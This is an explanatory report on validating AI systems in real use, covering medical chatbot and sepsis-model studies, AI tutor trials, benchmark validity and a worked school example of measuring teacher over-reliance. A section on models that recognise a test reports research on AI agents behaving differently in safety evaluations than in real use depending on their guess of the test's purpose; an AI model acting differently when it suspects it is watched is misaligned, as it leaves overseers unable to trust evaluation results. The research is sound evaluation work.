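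The difference in setting can be small, such as how a photograph is taken. Mirugwe describes an AI tool for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In its original validation, the tool detected 87% of cases. In public clinics in northern India it detected between 60% and 80%, and at worst it correctly cleared only 14% of the people who didn't have the disease. This was partly because the clinics photographed patients' eyes without dilating their pupils, which gave poorer images than those the developers had used.

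### People who change the result

A chatbot's results also depend on what people type and what they do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this effect by testing the same large language models (LLMs) alone and then with members of the public using them.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, one of them about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned 1,298 UK adults at random to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their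 own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the best action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| **Llama 3** | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| **Command R+** | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' final answers were much worse. In every chatbot group, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often but was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

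Information got lost in both directions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important details, though in seven of those the missing symptoms came up later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

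Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while the matching participants scored under 20%. They also replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than people, choosing the best action 57.3% of the time. Their results were also oddly uniform, with all ten choosing correctly or all ten choosing wrongly in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to how real people had done.

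The participants talked to the models between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. No participant was ill or frightened, and each earned £2.25. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether the people using them will. A model that asked better questions would presumably fix some of the problems. The study is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots but strong evidence about tests, because neither the exam scores nor the simulated patients predicted how the same models would perform with the participants.

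Professional training doesn't always solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it. The AI alone did better than the radiologists in both cases.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call the variety in how people phrase questions, interpret answers and adapt their work "user entropy". Their complaint is that most evaluators treat this as noise and try to remove it. They cite a workplace study in which generative AI did not free up time as its capabilities might suggest. Employees juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and found their days more fragmented. Schwartz and Waters have a stake in the argument, since they are setting up a forum to run large trials with real users for paying sponsors, but Bean's results support them on the main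 point. (NIST has also put people in front of AI systems, in a pilot called ARIA.)

### Models that recognise a test

The triage program sees only a patient's age, complaint and vital signs, so it cannot distinguish an old record from a person in the waiting room. A language model often has plenty of clues that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a recent model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an evaluation. If a model acts on that suspicion, its behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use, even if the test is otherwise well designed.

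In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Hsu and Arnesen compared how often AI agents made the right decision in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the study looked at moments when they met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations, whereas the natural worry is that models will behave better when they think someone is checking.

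The likely explanation is that the models misjudged the purpose of the test. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for it. That is only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing did. Success rates moved substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false.

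If success on a test depends on guessing the examiner's purpose, a model that guesses correctly could look safer in the test than it is in real use. The better results in real use are therefore not reassuring. Evaluators would need evidence from real use to know whether the test overstated or understated the model's safety. OpenAI is starting to track the difference between test and real-use results directly.

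### The same kind of product in different places

A buyer may also be wrong to assume that a product will work because a similar one has worked elsewhere, as three randomised trials of AI tutors, all published in 2026, suggest.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports on a tutor built on the Gemini model, which pupils used for eight weeks in teacher-led lessons. Their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a typical year's progress and enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained the most, which matters if a school buys a tutor to help those who have fallen behind.

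In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, together with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, a problem that a developer could have missed even after verifying every explanation it gave.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. They found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 36th percentile.

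These trials don't isolate the effect of context, because the tutors differed as well as the students, their ages and the way they used the software. The results may have differed because of the teachers in Sierra Leone, the eight-week limit or the product itself. Google DeepMind was also reporting on its own tutor. A head teacher who wants to know whether an AI tutor will help has the same difficulty, since any school will differ from all three trials in several ways at once, and the general claim that AI tutors work is too broad to validate.

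Mirugwe draws a similar contrast between two sepsis warning systems: Epic's first model and TREWS, a Johns Hopkins University system that nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design. A multi-hospital study linked TREWS to fewer sepsis deaths, faster antibiotics and shorter periods of organ failure. Mirugwe gives much of the credit to the clinicians' involvement. That may be right, but Mirugwe acknowledges that the systems also differed in their training data, their definition of the target and the support they had from hospitals.

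Models that score about the same on general benchmarks can perform differently on specific work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard the group expects of its employees, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2.

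None of the six models met that standard on any task. In research work, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as a grader. Epoch AI judged the models against its own needs, so the exercise comes close to validation in the strict sense. For the same reason, the 17-point gap applies to Epoch AI, and another organisation might find a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction.

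### Where the scores held up

A list of failures makes benchmarks and developers' tests look worse than they are. Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, is a counterexample. In response to criticism of the first model, Epic let each hospital system tune the new one on its own past patients. Epic's own checks at three sites found AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested the model independently on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, so Epic's figures were accurate on this measure and, for some hospitals, too low. The new model also outperformed the old one at every site.

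The other studies also show some agreement. The care-programme software predicted costs about as well as its developer could have hoped. Llama 3 chose the best action in 48.8% of scenarios when it worked alone, and the people who used it did not do significantly worse. Two of the Claude models that Epoch AI graded performed as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Benchmark scores seem most trustworthy when the real task closely resembles the test and the output is useful without interpretation, but these cases are too few to establish a rule.

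Even for Epic's second model, the AUC reported by the developer measured how well the model ranked patients, not how many alerts nurses would have to answer or which alert level would suit each hospital. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, depending on the site. The right alert level ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but not at Emory.

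The AUCs also exclude some of the patients who became ill soonest. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores varied too much. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients and to silence repeat alerts. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

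## How is a stakeholder's concern turned into a measurement?

A nurse's concern about too many sepsis alerts is easy to measure because anyone can count alerts. Many concerns are vaguer. A school might worry that its teachers rely too much on a chatbot, but nobody can observe over-reliance directly.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) uses the school's worry to illustrate a six-stage method for evaluating AI in the places where people use it. The school is imaginary and the paper gives no data for it, so all the school's figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

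### Whose concerns count?

The head teacher and the school district pay for the chatbot and answer for its use. Teachers use it. Pupils and parents may never open it, but a quiz that teaches something false still affects them. These groups would probably describe the problem differently. The head may fear paying for a tool that saves no time, while parents may wonder who is deciding what their children learn.

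Owners' concerns are the easiest to find because owners write them into budgets, policies and contracts. For teachers, Schwartz and colleagues suggest workshops, interviews and process mapping, in which people describe step by step how they do a job. These methods can reveal facts that no policy mentions, such as that teachers write most of their quizzes late on Sunday night. An evaluator can also use a language model to search the curriculum and school policies for concerns that workshop participants missed.

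People who are affected by the system but don't use it are harder to reach. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, cites an Alan Turing Institute workbook whose first step is to identify the groups a system is most likely to harm. In the school, those might be pupils with nobody at home who would notice a wrong answer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, wrote interview questions for affected communities and end users as well as for leaders, designers, developers and deployers. They have tried their method on two systems so far, one that tags business documents and one that allocates housing assistance.

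Companies rarely consult this widely. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who build AI systems. Typical end users had taken part in 58% of their projects. Although 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved any such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. The survey relied on volunteers, mostly from a paid research panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

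The timing also limited what stakeholders could change. The most common methods were prototype tests and usability tests, which happen after someone has decided what the system is for. None of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had set a system's objectives with its users or the people it affected. Eight said stakeholders' input could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the bad press.

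US guidance lets organisations decide how much to consult. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the AI Risk Management Framework that lists recommended actions, recommends consulting users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk could consult very few people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had objected to a draft of the framework that gave affected people only a "consultative" role, and wanted them to take part in the decisions. NIST is now revising the framework.

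### What if stakeholders disagree?

No system can meet needs that contradict each other outright, but most conflicts are about how much of one thing to give up for another. Suppose unrestricted use of the chatbot saves each teacher five hours a week and lets 35% of its errors reach pupils, while requiring a second check reduces the saving to two hours and the share of errors reaching pupils to 10%. The head might prefer unrestricted use, and the parents might prefer the second check.

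*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) covers the same problem in recommender systems, which choose what products, songs or articles to show people. Different groups need different metrics, so evaluators may need an explicit strategy for reaching an overall verdict. The school could add up weighted metrics, but the result would depend on the weights, and a good total could hide a bad outcome for pupils. It seems safer to report the two figures separately and agree on a limit, such as 15% of errors, that applies however much time is saved. The evaluators should record who set the limit and why.

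People can also agree on a word and disagree about what it means. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, address this for fairness. By their definition, a system *h* is fair if

Fʰ(· | s, d) = Fʰ(· | s′, d)

Here Fʰ is the distribution of some harm or benefit, *d* is the set of factors that justify treating people differently, and *s* and *s′* are two groups that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. In the school, the harm could be an uncorrected error in a quiz. Everyone might agree that family income belongs in *s*. But some parents may think that exam classes deserve more careful checking, which puts the exam year in *d*, while others think every class deserves the same care. Truong and colleagues don't claim to settle such disputes, but their formula is useful because parents who use it have to state exactly what they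 disagree about before anyone picks a metric.

### The four levels of measurement

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

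| Level | What it contains | In the school |
|---|---|---|
| **Background concept** | Everything people might mean by the term | Teachers stop checking, lose skills, teach identical lessons or let the chatbot choose topics |
| **Systematised concept** | An explicit definition, with indicators and a rule for combining them | Teachers use the chatbot's content without a check that they could make and the school expects; the indicator is the share of planted errors they pass on |
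| **Measurement instrument** | The procedures and materials that produce the numbers | Quiz drafts, planted errors, a scoring rule and two trained raters |
| **Measurements** | The results | 35% of planted errors passed on |

Evaluators move from the first level to the second by choosing one definition out of many (systematisation). They then build the instrument (operationalisation) and use it to collect data (application). Finally, they look for evidence that the instrument and its results are valid, a step Wallach and colleagues call interrogation. They may go back and change the definition based on what they find.

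Separating the levels mainly helps by letting more people join the argument. A parent who can't find a fault in a scoring script can still read a definition and say that it leaves something out. In Wallach and colleagues' running example, evaluators measure how much of a model's output demeans certain social groups by counting patterns such as comparing a group to animals. People with disabilities might point out that the list omits a common pattern, calling them "inspirational".

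Machine learning researchers often skip the second level. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotyping in language models, came with only broad definitions of a stereotype, so the online workers who helped create them had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. The resulting scores mix several concepts in unknown proportions.

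Wallach and colleagues support the framework with examples, but they don't test whether teams that use it end up with better measurements. They also concede that getting the field to adopt it would take a lot of work. Still, writing down a definition before building a test takes little effort, and it would have exposed the problem with these two.

### Measuring over-reliance in a school

Schwartz and colleagues start with the school's concern that teachers and students "might defer their own decisions and judgments to an educational chatbot". To make this specific enough to observe, they narrow it to changes in how people review content and defer decisions. They suggest watching how often a teacher checks an AI-generated quiz against the required learning outcomes.

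A teacher can glance at a quiz without checking it, so the school might prefer to plant errors and see whether teachers find them. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar method. Students built chatbots, and a hidden program rewrote some of the replies to be fluent but wrong. Students who had set up their chatbots poorly got more wrong replies. That suited a lesson about AI mistakes, but the school would need to give every teacher the same number of errors to make the results comparable.

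Suppose 40 teachers each receive 15 quiz drafts in their own subject over five weeks. Five come from the chatbot and contain one planted error each, such as a wrong answer in the key. Another five contain similar errors but come from a colleague. The last five are chatbot drafts with no errors. Teachers edit the drafts as they normally would, and a staff member corrects every quiz before pupils see it.

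The test includes drafts without errors because a teacher who rejected every draft would otherwise get a perfect score. Safety tests that measure how often a model refuses harmful requests had the same problem, because a model can do well on them by refusing nearly everything. Researchers therefore built separate tests of over-refusal, which penalise models for refusing harmless requests.

Under the scoring rule, a teacher has "passed on" an error if it is still in the returned quiz, or if an edit has left the question wrong in the same way. A teacher has "caught" it if they corrected it, deleted the question or added a note about it. If a teacher removed the error by luck while rewording a question for style, it still counts as passed on unless their notes or chat history show that they had noticed the problem.

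**Rater agreement.** Because the rule calls for judgement, two raters score all 200 chatbot drafts that contain errors, without seeing each other's answers.

| | Rater B: passed on | Rater B: caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: passed on** | 60 | 12 |
| **Rater A: caught** | 8 | 120 |

The raters agree on 180 of the 200 drafts, or 90%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

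κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Rater A chose "passed on" for 72 drafts (36%) and rater B for 68 (34%). If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have said "passed on" 0.36 × 0.34 = 12.2% of the time and "caught" 0.64 × 0.66 = 42.2% of the time. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.545, so κ = (0.90 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and most researchers would accept 0.78.

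Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is rare. If each rater had chosen "passed on" for only 12 drafts, and both had chosen it for the same draft only twice, they would still have agreed on 90% of all drafts, but kappa would have been 0.11.

The raters discuss the 20 drafts on which they disagreed and count half of them as passed on, which brings the estimate to 70 of 200, or 35%. The estimate would have been 30% if they had counted none of the disputed drafts and 40% if they had counted all of them, so the number of disputes is worth reporting along with the result.

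The 40 teachers are only a sample, so the estimate also needs an interval. Treating the 200 drafts as independent would make it too narrow, because a teacher who is careless with one quiz is more likely to be careless with the next. If the correlation between one teacher's results is 0.3, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, which leaves the equivalent of 91 independent drafts. The 95% interval is then

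0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 91) = 0.35 ± 0.10

The true share for teachers like these could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 45%.

Tired teachers may miss errors from any source, so this figure alone does not show over-reliance on the chatbot. Suppose the same teachers pass on 40 of the 200 errors in their colleague's drafts, or 20%. The difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 28 if the two sets of drafts are treated as separate samples. Comparing each teacher with themselves would probably narrow the interval. The teachers seem to check the chatbot's drafts less carefully than a colleague's, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

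The school has only one indicator. If it had several, it would also need a rule for combining them, such as the scoring tree NIST used in its ARIA pilot.

### Four types of validity

High agreement between raters shows that the measurement is reliable, but not that it is valid. Researchers divide validity into types in different ways, and Wallach and colleagues list seven. Four types are especially useful for validating AI systems.

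**Construct validity** is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a failure of construct validity in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, so the test can mistake poor reasoning for social bias.

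Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

The school's indicator has a similar weakness. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), a teacher warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a colleague without grounding in the subject would pass it on. The 35% may therefore partly measure how well teachers know their subjects. The comparison with a colleague's drafts helps. The school could also ask teachers afterwards to find the errors they had missed, since errors they still can't find are weak evidence of reliance.

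**Criterion validity** is the extent to which a measurement agrees with, or predicts, a separate outcome that people care about. The simulated patients in the medical chatbot trial lacked it, because their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. To test whether planted errors are a good guide to what happens in class, the school could check whether teachers who pass on more of them also leave more genuine errors in their ordinary lessons.

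**Ecological validity** is the extent to which test conditions resemble those of ordinary life. The eye-disease tool's original validation lacked it because the photographs were clearer than those the Indian clinics took. For the school, research ethics make ecological validity harder to achieve. Schwartz and colleagues say participants should give informed consent and learn about the system's known failures before a trial. This is right, but a teacher who has just read that the chatbot makes mistakes will probably look for them more carefully than in everyday use.

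**Consequential validity** concerns the effects of measuring something and acting on the result. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which tools for detecting toxic language neglected differences in culture and dialect, and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. A website that deleted whatever these tools flagged would have silenced some of the people it meant to protect. In the school, the head might use the scores in teachers' annual appraisals. Teachers could respond by hiding their use of the chatbot, and the school would then know less about over-reliance than before the trial.

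### Why good measurements are hard to find

Data that are already available may not measure the stakeholder's concern. The chatbot's logs record how often each teacher uses it, and the school could call the heaviest users over-reliant without running a trial. But *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* describes a teacher who had the AI write a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using it to write tests and checked them against the textbook, as the school would want, yet he would be among the worst cases if the school judged by usage alone. Health systems made a similar mistake when they used the cost of care as a measure of need.

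Even a good indicator can get worse once people have a reason to improve their scores. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. If the head announced that nobody should pass on more than 10% of planted errors, teachers would learn to recognize planted errors. They might catch every wrong date and still let the chatbot decide what to teach.

This can happen without anyone cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how it affects popular benchmarks. Developers keep the techniques that raise the score, so their methods gradually become suited to that particular test. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind than on GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems.

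Effects that build up slowly are also difficult to measure because a trial may end before they appear. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish between a system's immediate outputs, changes in how people work, and long-term results such as how much pupils learn. A five-week trial might show that teachers check less, but it could not show whether, after three years, they had become worse at writing a quiz without help.

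Repeating the trial every year would help only if it were large enough. Suppose the share of errors passed on rose from 35% to 40% in a year. With 40 new teachers each time, the interval around that change would be about 14 points either way, so the school couldn't distinguish the rise from chance. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take around 300 teachers a year, far more than most schools employ. Following the same teachers would reduce the number needed, but some would leave and the rest would get used to the test.

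The school could make its measurement more reliable by narrowing the concept. If it planted only wrong dates, a computer could score the results and there would be no disagreements between raters. But the school would learn nothing about teachers who let the chatbot choose which parts of a topic to leave out. NIST notes this trade-off in its outline, saying that a less rich concept may be more reliable to measure but reveals less about the system, which reduces validity.

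A broad concept is not necessarily more valid, because if raters can't agree on what counts as "deferring judgement", their scores won't support any conclusion. The school probably has to narrow the concept until two sensible raters mostly agree, then state what it left out.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how often researchers deal with these problems when they build tests for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

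Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness, that have many possible meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers took all the questions for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of the questions for another 27.0%, from whatever datasets were easy to get.

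Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared models. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference or chance. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

The review's percentages are approximate because its raters agreed only moderately. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average kappa was 0.524. (This version of kappa assumes that guesses would be spread evenly over the possible answers. By the same version, the school's raters would score 0.80.) The review also covers only papers from 2024 or earlier and excludes tests that companies released without academic review.

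The overall picture is still convincing, because Desai and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They compared benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept and found that the rankings of models often correlated only weakly. The scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept did. A concept like bias may have several unrelated parts, so weak correlation doesn't prove that the tests are bad. But a buyer who sees a single "safety" score should ask which part of the concept it covers.

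Some benchmarks do much better. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for its stated purpose of measuring performance on school maths problems, but are more doubtful when people treat the score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance by March 2026, described consistent practices for supporting validity as "only beginning to emerge".

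### Why not just ask people?

Asking teachers is simpler than planting errors and calculating kappas and intervals, and for some concerns it is also the better method. If the school wants to know whether teachers find their work less satisfying, or whether parents trust the quizzes, the best evidence available is what those people report. NIST suggests that evaluators could also leave user satisfaction to surveys.

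Interviews can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. One participant in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* complained that ChatGPT was "not an O-level teacher", meaning it could explain a topic in far more depth than that exam requires. Such an explanation may contain no false statements, so the planted-error trial would miss the problem. A school that held interviews first could add material at the wrong level to its list of planted errors.

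Asking teachers about over-reliance works badly, because they can't report errors they didn't notice. Schwartz and colleagues similarly argue that when surveys ask executives what their companies have gained from AI, the answers may reflect the executives' hopes more than any change in the work. They recommend comparing what people say with records of what they did. In the school, that means comparing teachers' accounts with their chat histories and edited quizzes.

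NIST warns that leaving a concept abstract can make an evaluation less valid, slower and more expensive, as well as less precise and reliable. Surveys may therefore not save money, and badly worded questions can miss what people care about as completely as a badly chosen metric can.

NIST also accepts that some high-level objectives, especially heavily debated ones about ethical behaviour, "may never be fully addressable" by TEVV methods. In its risk management framework, it asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. For the school, one of those might be the parents' question about who should decide what their children learn. A trial can show how often teachers let the chatbot decide, but parents, teachers and the district would still have to debate how often is acceptable.

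## How is a validation exercise planned and run?

The school now has an indicator of over-reliance, the share of planted errors that teachers pass on. It still has to decide who takes part in the trial, what result would be good enough and what happens afterwards. Most published methods for making these decisions are only proposals. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate CIRCLE, their six-stage method, with an imaginary classroom and report no trial. NIST's TEVV-Athlon is a draft. FRAME, the forum that Schwartz and Waters are setting up, is still building its test environment and has reported no results. The exception is NIST's ARIA pilot, which combined model testing, field testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and produced results.

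### CIRCLE's six stages

The six stages of CIRCLE are contextualise, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Each stage produces a document that the next stage starts from, so a reader can trace a figure in the findings back to the concern that prompted the measurement.

| Stage | Starts from | What people do | Output document |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Stakeholders' concerns, policies and other records | Agree on what to evaluate, and for whom | Context brief |
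| **Design** | Context brief | Choose methods, scenarios and participants | Evaluation design plan |
| **Execution** | Design plan | Recruit and train participants, run the trial, keep logs | Evaluation execution plan |
| **Analysis** | Logs and transcripts from the trial | Score behaviour and compare it with automated tests | Findings synthesis report |
| **Insights** | Findings report | Discuss the results with stakeholders and write them up | Stakeholder insights brief |
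| **Monitoring** | Insights brief | Track how use changes after adoption | Continuous monitoring plan |

The context brief names the construct and records the system's purpose, its legal and ethical limits, the practical constraints and what is at stake for the people affected. If the brief records that teachers write quizzes late on Sunday night, for example, planners will know that a trial in a quiet room on a Tuesday morning would not match real use.

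In the design stage, evaluators choose their methods. Benchmarks are the cheapest and show whether a model's output is correct. Usability studies show where people get confused or give up. Field tests show what people do with the system in realistic conditions, and studies lasting months or years can detect effects that build slowly. Ethics, legal and privacy experts also join at this stage. For example, a school would need to consult them before planting errors in its teachers' work.

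During the trial, participants follow a code of conduct that explains how to report harm, and evaluators can run automated tests on the same scenarios. Trials rarely go to plan, so Schwartz and colleagues want every departure recorded. If eight of the 40 teachers dropped out during exam season, the 32 who stayed might be the ones with the most time to check quizzes, and the result would look better than it should. The output of the finished trial is, oddly, called an "execution plan", but the analysts mostly need the transcripts and raw results, which Schwartz and colleagues list in an appendix as outcomes of this stage.

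They also describe writing the scoring rubrics in the analysis stage, which seems too late. Raters who had already seen the quizzes could unknowingly write rules that suited the school. It would be safer to write the rubric during design and try it on a few practice quizzes.

In the insights stage, evaluators take the results back to the participants for a guided discussion. Teachers might explain that they missed the most errors in the week when school reports were due, which evaluators couldn't learn from the chat logs. Evaluators then keep tracking the same constructs after the system is adopted and revise the context brief based on what they find. After three workshops in 2025, NIST described best practices for monitoring AI systems in use as "nascent" and noted repeated calls for guidance on field studies.

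### NIST's Events, Tools and Blocks

TEVV-Athlon has four stages, which Marks lists as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first sets out its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. It then decides what to measure and how, collects the data, and works out what the results mean for its decision. The sequence is similar to the one social scientists use to turn a vague concept into a measurement they can defend.

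The method produces an assessment that NIST also calls a TEVV-Athlon. Evaluators use a set of Events and Tools to test the system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST constructs an example in the draft to show how the parts fit together.

The school's trial could take the same form. Over-reliance would be the concept. One Block might cover how well teachers check drafts, and another might cover how much time they save, since the head also cares about that. The five weeks of quiz editing would be one Event and could supply data for both Blocks. Another Event might be running the chatbot on several hundred exam questions, with no teachers involved, to find out how often it makes mistakes. The Tools could include the scoring rule and the software that logs edits.

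Splitting the assessment like this makes gaps easier to see. If no Event supplies data on what pupils learn, the school can either add one or admit that it isn't measuring learning. According to Marks, NIST recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing, to guard against Goodhart's law.

The two methods differ most in how they start and end. CIRCLE, by Schwartz and colleagues, starts with the concerns of people outside the development team, including communities. TEVV-Athlon starts with the organisation's objectives, so a school could complete all four stages without consulting parents and miss their concerns. CIRCLE also continues into monitoring, whereas TEVV-Athlon ends with interpretation.

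Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, suggests that anyone about to rely on an evaluation ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. A buyer can ask the same questions of a supplier that sends an impressive report. The last is probably the hardest to answer from a template.

### What counts as a pass?

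Neither set of stages specifies what result would justify adopting the chatbot. Schwartz and colleagues include "target parameters" in the first stage but don't explain how to use them to make a decision. The school needs to write down its acceptance criteria, the results that would justify adoption, before anyone sees the data. If it waits until afterwards, a head who has already paid for the licence could easily decide that 18% is close enough to 15%.

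Suppose the parents and the head agree that teachers may pass on no more than 15% of planted errors. Unrestricted use clearly fails, since the first trial's interval started at 25%. The school then tries the chatbot with a compulsory second check in a new trial of the same size, and the estimate falls to 10%, with an interval from about 4% to 16%. The estimate is within the limit, but the interval extends above 15%, so the trial hasn't shown that the true share is within the limit.

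The criterion therefore has to specify whether the estimate or the top of its interval must be below 15%. If the school requires the top of the interval to be below 15%, an estimate of 10% would pass only with about 60 teachers instead of 40. The school would need more than 60 to give the system a good chance of passing, because the estimate could easily come out at 12% by chance.

A decision rule also has to cover unclear results. The school could adopt the chatbot if the whole interval is below 15%, refuse it if the whole interval is above, and otherwise limit it to volunteers while running one larger trial. The rule should name the person who decides. It should also set the size of the larger trial in advance, because a school that keeps adding teachers until it gets the result it wants is more likely to get that result by chance.

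A trial can reveal problems that fixed criteria don't cover. For example, teachers might catch every planted error but stop asking one another for help. A sensible compromise is to let an unexpected problem stop the adoption, with written reasons, but never let an unexpected benefit make up for a failed criterion.

### What is the comparison?

The medical chatbot trial compared chatbot users with a control group and found no evidence that the chatbots helped people decide what to do. Without the control group, the results could have suggested that they did.

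Schwartz and colleagues recommend planning comparison groups during the design stage to rule out other explanations for a result. Random assignment is the most reliable method, but evaluators have to choose what to assign. If the school gave the chatbot to half its teachers at random, some would share their quizzes with colleagues in the other half, and the two groups would become more alike. Assigning whole schools avoids this, but a district with eight schools has only eight units to compare.

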